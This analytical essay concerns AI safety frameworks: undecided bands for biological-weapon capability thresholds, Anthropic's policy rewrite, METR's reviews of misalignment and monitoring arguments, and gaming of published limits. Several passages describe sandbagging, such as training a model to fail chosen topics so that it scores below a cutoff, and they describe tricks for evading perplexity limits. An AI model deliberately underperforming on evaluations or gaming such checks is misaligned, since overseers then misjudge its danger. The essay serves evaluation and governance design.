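A 2026 proposal, made in response to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5, would keep the existing thresholds for biological weapons as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would correspond to a bottleneck in making a weapon and to something the developer can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task with the model or how much of the model's work people have to correct. When a model reached a level, the developer would apply safeguards it had committed to in advance.

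To show that a model has crossed a threshold defined by a finished weapon, a developer needs evidence from something close to the whole process of making one. It can't ethically collect that evidence, so it has to rely on proxies. To conclude that the model has not crossed, it only has to point to one missing or uncertain step. Proxy evidence can therefore always seem suggestive but insufficient, and developers will tend to conclude that the model has not crossed, even if everyone involved is honest.

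This is right only when the framework requires proof of danger. If the developer has to show safety, as with Opus 4, the same lack of evidence is a reason not to clear the model.

Doubt about whether a model can help with a step is also evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, and for each one there is an independent 80% chance that the model can get a novice through it. The chance that it can get a novice through all five is 33%, so it has probably not crossed the threshold. But the most likely classification shouldn't decide what protection the model gets. In Heron's case, the safeguards are worth having even if the chance is only 5%.

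Warning levels would help by triggering some safeguards when the evidence is only partial. Anthropic already acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible for automated research. Google's lower levels for weapons differ from its critical levels mainly in referring to "significant" rather than "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google never explains the difference. A vague lower threshold only adds a second line that developers can't be sure a model has crossed, so the most useful part of the proposal is its requirement that the levels be measurable.

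Choosing those levels would be difficult, and the proposal gives no figures. A model that halves the time for one step may barely shorten the whole project. If design takes 20 days and laboratory work takes 80, halving the design time shortens the project by only 10%. The developer would need a threat model good enough to identify which steps hold attackers back. Each level would also have its own undecided band, since trials that measure time and corrections are usually small. An unclear result would matter less, though, because less would depend on any one level.

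### A model clause

For Heron's fifty-problem test, a framework could include the following clause.

The developer clears a model that solves 26 problems or fewer, unless testers find signs of underperformance, and classifies a model that solves 34 or more as above the threshold. Any other result is undecided. While a result is undecided, the developer gives the model only to vetted users, keeps its biology filters on and does not publish the weights. It runs one laboratory exercise, with cutoffs set beforehand, and repeats a test only after documenting an error in the first run. The head of safety, who has no responsibility for research or products, decides within 60 days of the first score or before the developer releases a more capable model, whichever is sooner, and cannot extend the deadline. If the question is still open at the deadline, the developer treats the model as above the threshold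 until new evidence of a different kind clears it. The developer publishes the score, the cutoffs and the interim safeguards within 15 business days. After the decision, it publishes all results and its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

The lower cutoff fits the costs assumed earlier. If Heron was equally likely before the test to have a true rate of 50% or 70%, a score of 27 leaves a 6.5% chance that Heron is dangerous, just above the 5% at which safeguards become worthwhile.

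Suppose Heron scores 30 on 10 January, with no sign of underperformance. The developer releases it to vetted biologists with the filters on and publishes the score by the end of the month. In the laboratory exercise, 9 of 20 novices succeed with Heron and 6 of 20 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the result falls between the exercise's cutoffs. The product team asks to run the fifty problems again with a new prompt, but the head of safety refuses because nobody has found an error in the first run.

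The deadline passes on 11 March, and the developer classifies Heron as above the threshold. It can now offer Heron to the public, but only with the full safeguards. In July the six-month trial shows that Heron gives novices no meaningful help, and the head of safety agrees to lift the safeguards. The developer needs separate results for Kestrel, which launches that month.

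## Whether the band should be written into the framework

The model clause for Heron would put two cutoffs, a deadline and a default into a public document before anyone tested the model. A developer could instead let its staff judge each result as it came in. Nobody seems to have argued in print for or against writing an undecided band into a safety framework, but people have argued at length about fixed thresholds in general, and much of what they say also applies to bands.

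### Agreeing on the rule before the results

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who design cybersecurity tests, make the best published case for fixing the rule early. They advise developers to work backwards from the decision a test will inform. The developer describes the threat, picks the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and then sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. That level should be "reasonably easy to resolve", meaning that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They consider disputes at the design stage far less of a problem than disputes over finished results.

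They don't explain why, but one reason is that a product manager doesn't know before the test whether a cutoff of 26 or 31 will help the release, whereas everyone involved knows once Heron has scored 30.

The paper's own example suggests that a band is compatible with the demand for consensus, because experts can agree on which results are undecided. In that example, the threshold is a model that can write code which spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. Suppose a developer runs 50 attempts and 5 succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, so honest experts can't agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. But with a 5% error limit on each side, the developer would clear a model that succeeds at most once, declare it dangerous at 10 or more successes, and call anything from 2 to 9 undecided, so every expert can agree that this result falls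 in the band.

A band can also make agreement too easy. Designers who disagree could widen it until nobody objects, but a test that left every score from 5 to 45 out of 50 undecided would rarely clear a model or show that it is dangerous. A developer should therefore publish how often its test will give an undecided result. On Heron's fifty-problem test, a model with a true rate of 60% would score in the band 69% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50% or 70% would do so about a third of the time.

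Published cutoffs would also show how much risk a developer accepts. Anyone who knew that Heron's developer clears models at 26 correct answers or fewer could work out that it would wrongly clear a model at 70% about 0.6% of the time. Raising the cutoff by four questions, to 30, would increase that chance to 8.5%, making a missed danger fifteen times as likely. Nobody could do this calculation if the framework said only that a model must be "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

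Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Published cutoffs are precise enough to check. If Anthropic had not published its figure of 5× uplift, Ho and Berg could not have noticed that such an uplift might be impossible. But Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, is also wary of the current enthusiasm for verification. She thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for it, and that companies and outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence.

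Her caution applies to biology tests too, though less strongly. An error rate of 0.6% covers only sampling error, and readers could easily mistake it for the chance that the developer is wrong about the real danger. The developer should publish its estimate of the proxy gap beside the error rate, or say that it has none.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Tests can go out of date faster than a company revises its framework, which is an argument for flexibility. Anthropic has made this argument more than any other developer. It dropped its sixfold buffer partly for this reason, then went much further toward flexibility in its February 2026 rewrite.

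One reason was the "zone of ambiguity" Anthropic had run into with its biology tests. Preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and a slow laboratory trial hadn't resolved the doubt.

The company could still protect its own models, and it found the burden of doing so reasonable. But it had also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, and it couldn't make a strong public case about a danger it wasn't sure existed.

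Two other pressures led to the rewrite. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and one company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It chose public but nonbinding goals and Risk Reports instead.

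Much of this counts against single thresholds. Anthropic's policy included a rule for the company's own safeguards when it was unsure whether a model was dangerous, but its plan for persuading others depended on eventually having clear evidence. If Anthropic had written in its 2023 policy that some evaluations would be inconclusive, and what it would then ask of governments, it could have made a more modest case in 2025 by reporting an outcome it had predicted and making the request it had planned. Given the politics, the request might well have failed anyway.

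The criticism also applies to bands, which Anthropic had tried in its 2025 biology tests. Within about four months, a new model scored above the rule-in cutoff on both virology tasks, but Anthropic still couldn't classify it. If the framework had contained those cutoffs, they would have been useless within half a year.

This is a good reason to leave specific scores out of a framework, but a weak reason to leave out the rest of the rule. The framework can state which error rates the developer accepts, who decides, how long they may take and which safeguards apply in the meantime. The developer can then set the scores for each model before testing begins, much as ILAC requires laboratories and customers to agree on a decision rule before measuring. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate how long a set of tests will stay relevant and plan how to maintain it. A framework could also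 give every cutoff an expiry date. Staff could still replace a cutoff that no longer worked, but they would have to do so before seeing the next model's score.

None of this would have made the laboratory trial finish sooner. Flexible wording doesn't either.

### One threshold with the burden on the developer

A simpler framework would have one threshold and require the developer to show that each model is below it. The developer would treat any model it could not rule out as having crossed the threshold, so it would not need a separate rule-in threshold. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies worked roughly this way, although the company never presented them as an alternative to a band. This approach would give staff a single threshold to argue about and outsiders a single claim to check. It has the same effect as precautionary classification, so it suits cases where safeguards impose little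 burden.

It works less well when adequate safeguards don't exist. Suppose the only full protection against Heron is to withhold it, which means a loss of 40 on the scale where releasing a dangerous model means a loss of 100. The developer could also release Heron to vetted users with partial filters, which means a loss of 4 and prevents half of the harm. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) If q is the probability that Heron is dangerous, the expected loss is 100q for an open release, 4 + 50q for the limited release and 40 for withholding it.

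| Probability that Heron is dangerous | Open release | Limited release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **5** | 6.5 | 40 |
| 25% | 25 | **16.5** | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 44 | **40** |

The limited release has the lowest expected loss whenever q is between 8% and 72%. The earlier band existed because a further test was worthwhile. This one would exist even if no further test were possible, because the limited release is a useful option between full release and withholding. A rule that treats every doubtful model as having crossed the threshold would require the developer to withhold Heron at q = 25%, with more than twice the expected loss of the limited release.

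A company under such a rule may avoid making the finding that triggers it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, lists this among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which could have misled the public about the risk.

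OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept a heavy precaution on suspicion alone. But OpenAI did so for only 26 days, and doubt about whether a model could help someone make biological weapons could last for years.

Defenders of the single threshold can reasonably reply that the company supplies the figures for the middle option, and it has a strong incentive to claim that withholding the model is expensive and that partial filters are effective. If the filters prevented only a tenth of the harm, the limited release would have an expected loss of 4 + 90q. No value of q makes that lower than both of the other options, so the band would disappear. A framework with a band therefore has to state what the interim measures must achieve, and someone other than the product team has to test whether they do.

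### Reactions to Anthropic's rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks it preserves the original aims of such policies, which were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He also thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block a release, because its writers are then more likely to be candid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays these views in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and disagrees with most of them.

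Mowshowitz asks who decides whether a developer has made the "strong argument" that the new policy recommends. Presumably the company does, and even readers who trust Anthropic might not want OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He also objects that the policy has no gate a model must pass before release. Reports come every three to six months and new models about every two months, although Anthropic has promised to update its assessment when it releases a new model. Mowshowitz concedes that a government veto would create a different danger, because officials could use it as leverage over the company.

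Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't build the required safeguards. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on a closer reading. The old commitment had an escape clause for cases where competitors did less, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A company that invoked the clause would have been tempted to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot, and they preferred an honest account of what the company would do. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

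None of these writers discusses an undecided band, and the extra threshold Mowshowitz wants for automated research is an intermediate warning level. But Karnofsky's point about candour matters for anyone designing an undecided band. If "undecided" has nearly the same consequences as "crossed", staff will be under the same pressure to avoid saying it, and if it has no consequences, it becomes the easiest verdict to give. The Heron clause takes a middle course by allowing a limited release for at most 60 days. No developer has tried this, so we can only guess whether it would keep staff honest.

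Mowshowitz's question also applies to a band, though more narrowly. Someone at the company still chooses the cutoffs, but they do so once, in public, and anyone can then tell from the number of correct answers where a model falls.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

The alternative to fixed cutoffs is a written argument that the risk is low, and outside reviewers had several chances to test such arguments in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as a series of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Two of them describe the problem as "unlikely" and the other two as only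 "somewhat unlikely". Unless a company ties such words to figures, one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%. With the costs assumed for Heron, those readers would make opposite decisions about safeguards.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

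The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their text, but it redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions.

This result partly supports using written arguments, because reviewers who saw only a score and two cutoffs would have learned nothing about the company's monitoring. But the actual reviewers accepted the conclusion for a reason that will stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's policy also appears to attach no automatic consequence when reviewers find the conclusion probably true but the argument for it inadequate, which is an undecided result even though it doesn't come from a test score.

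METR found something similar for automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The first sign that the warning may have been due therefore came almost four months late, and a delay that long makes an early warning much less useful.

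Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Cotra wants outside scientists to form their own views from the evidence, but here they mostly have to trust METR.

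Outside criticism can still improve an argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version.

Outsiders would need less access to check a published band, since they could do most of the checking with the score, the number of tasks and the cutoffs. For automated research and misalignment, though, no single score comes close to measuring the danger, so developers have to make an argument. A framework could still apply the idea of a band to that argument by naming the reviewer in advance and stating which safeguards apply if the reviewer finds the argument inadequate or thinks the model may have crossed a threshold. Nobody has proposed this in quite these terms, but it would partly answer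 Mowshowitz's question about who decides.

### Models that never leave the band

A band could make it easy for developers to leave a model's status unresolved. This objection, too, has to be reconstructed, but the record supports it. OpenAI remained unsure about its models' biological abilities from ChatGPT agent to Astra. This did little harm because the full safeguards were in place, but it would have been more worrying under the lighter interim measures that make a band attractive to companies.

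A deadline deals with this for one model, but not for a series. Under the Heron clause, each new model would get its own 60 days, so a company that released a slightly better model every two months could always have its newest one in the band.

The framework could prevent this by applying a model's status to its successors. If Heron's deadline passed in March without an answer, the developer would treat Heron as above the threshold, and would do the same with Ibis, a more capable model released in April, from its first day. Ibis would lose that status only if its own results, or later evidence about Heron, ruled out the dangerous ability. The rule's weakness is that one unlucky result could lead the developer to treat a whole line of harmless models as above the threshold, so the developer needs a test good enough to clear them.

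### Gaming a published limit

Publishing the edge of a band also gives developers a target. The best recent evidence on this problem is a public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, although it concerns a limit on overall ability rather than a band.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, then over N tokens

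perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

The quantity inside the exponential is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He suggested that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

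Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could get around such a limit by never using the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and no limit would stop it. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices, such as a change in how the model divides text into tokens.

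That choice also distorts comparisons between honest companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 9.1. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, and only the second appears near the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard.

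Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The largest is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from the exchange. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. A company held back by the limit would have an incentive to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

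Others have estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit at that level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with public weights improve about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models do overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

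Larsen and colleagues still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think people would notice the worst cheating and could improve the standard over time. They also consider a limit on perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit refers to a concrete measurement. Anyone who rejects published cutoffs because companies will game them has to explain why companies wouldn't also game a written argument, which gives them more freedom.

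The letter Z example has a counterpart in capability tests. Suppose Heron would solve 70% of the fifty problems, which are spread evenly over ten topics, and the developer trains it to fail every problem in three of the topics. Its expected score drops from 35 to 24.5, below the rule-out threshold of 26, but it is just as useful on the other seven. The developer's intent can be hard to judge, because removing papers on dangerous techniques from the training data would also lower the score, and that might make the model safer. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and try to bring out hidden abilities with further training. If a little training restores Heron's 70%, the ability was probably still there.

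A band moves the temptation to aim for a score just below the cutoff to the band's lower edge, where the first restrictions begin. Publishing the cutoffs and keeping the test problems secret may not prevent this, because the developer's own staff may know the problems. The developer could instead give the cutoffs to an outside body before testing and publish them with the results. The rule would still be fixed in advance, and the people training the model wouldn't know which score to aim for. However, outsiders couldn't object to a badly chosen cutoff until the developer had already used it.
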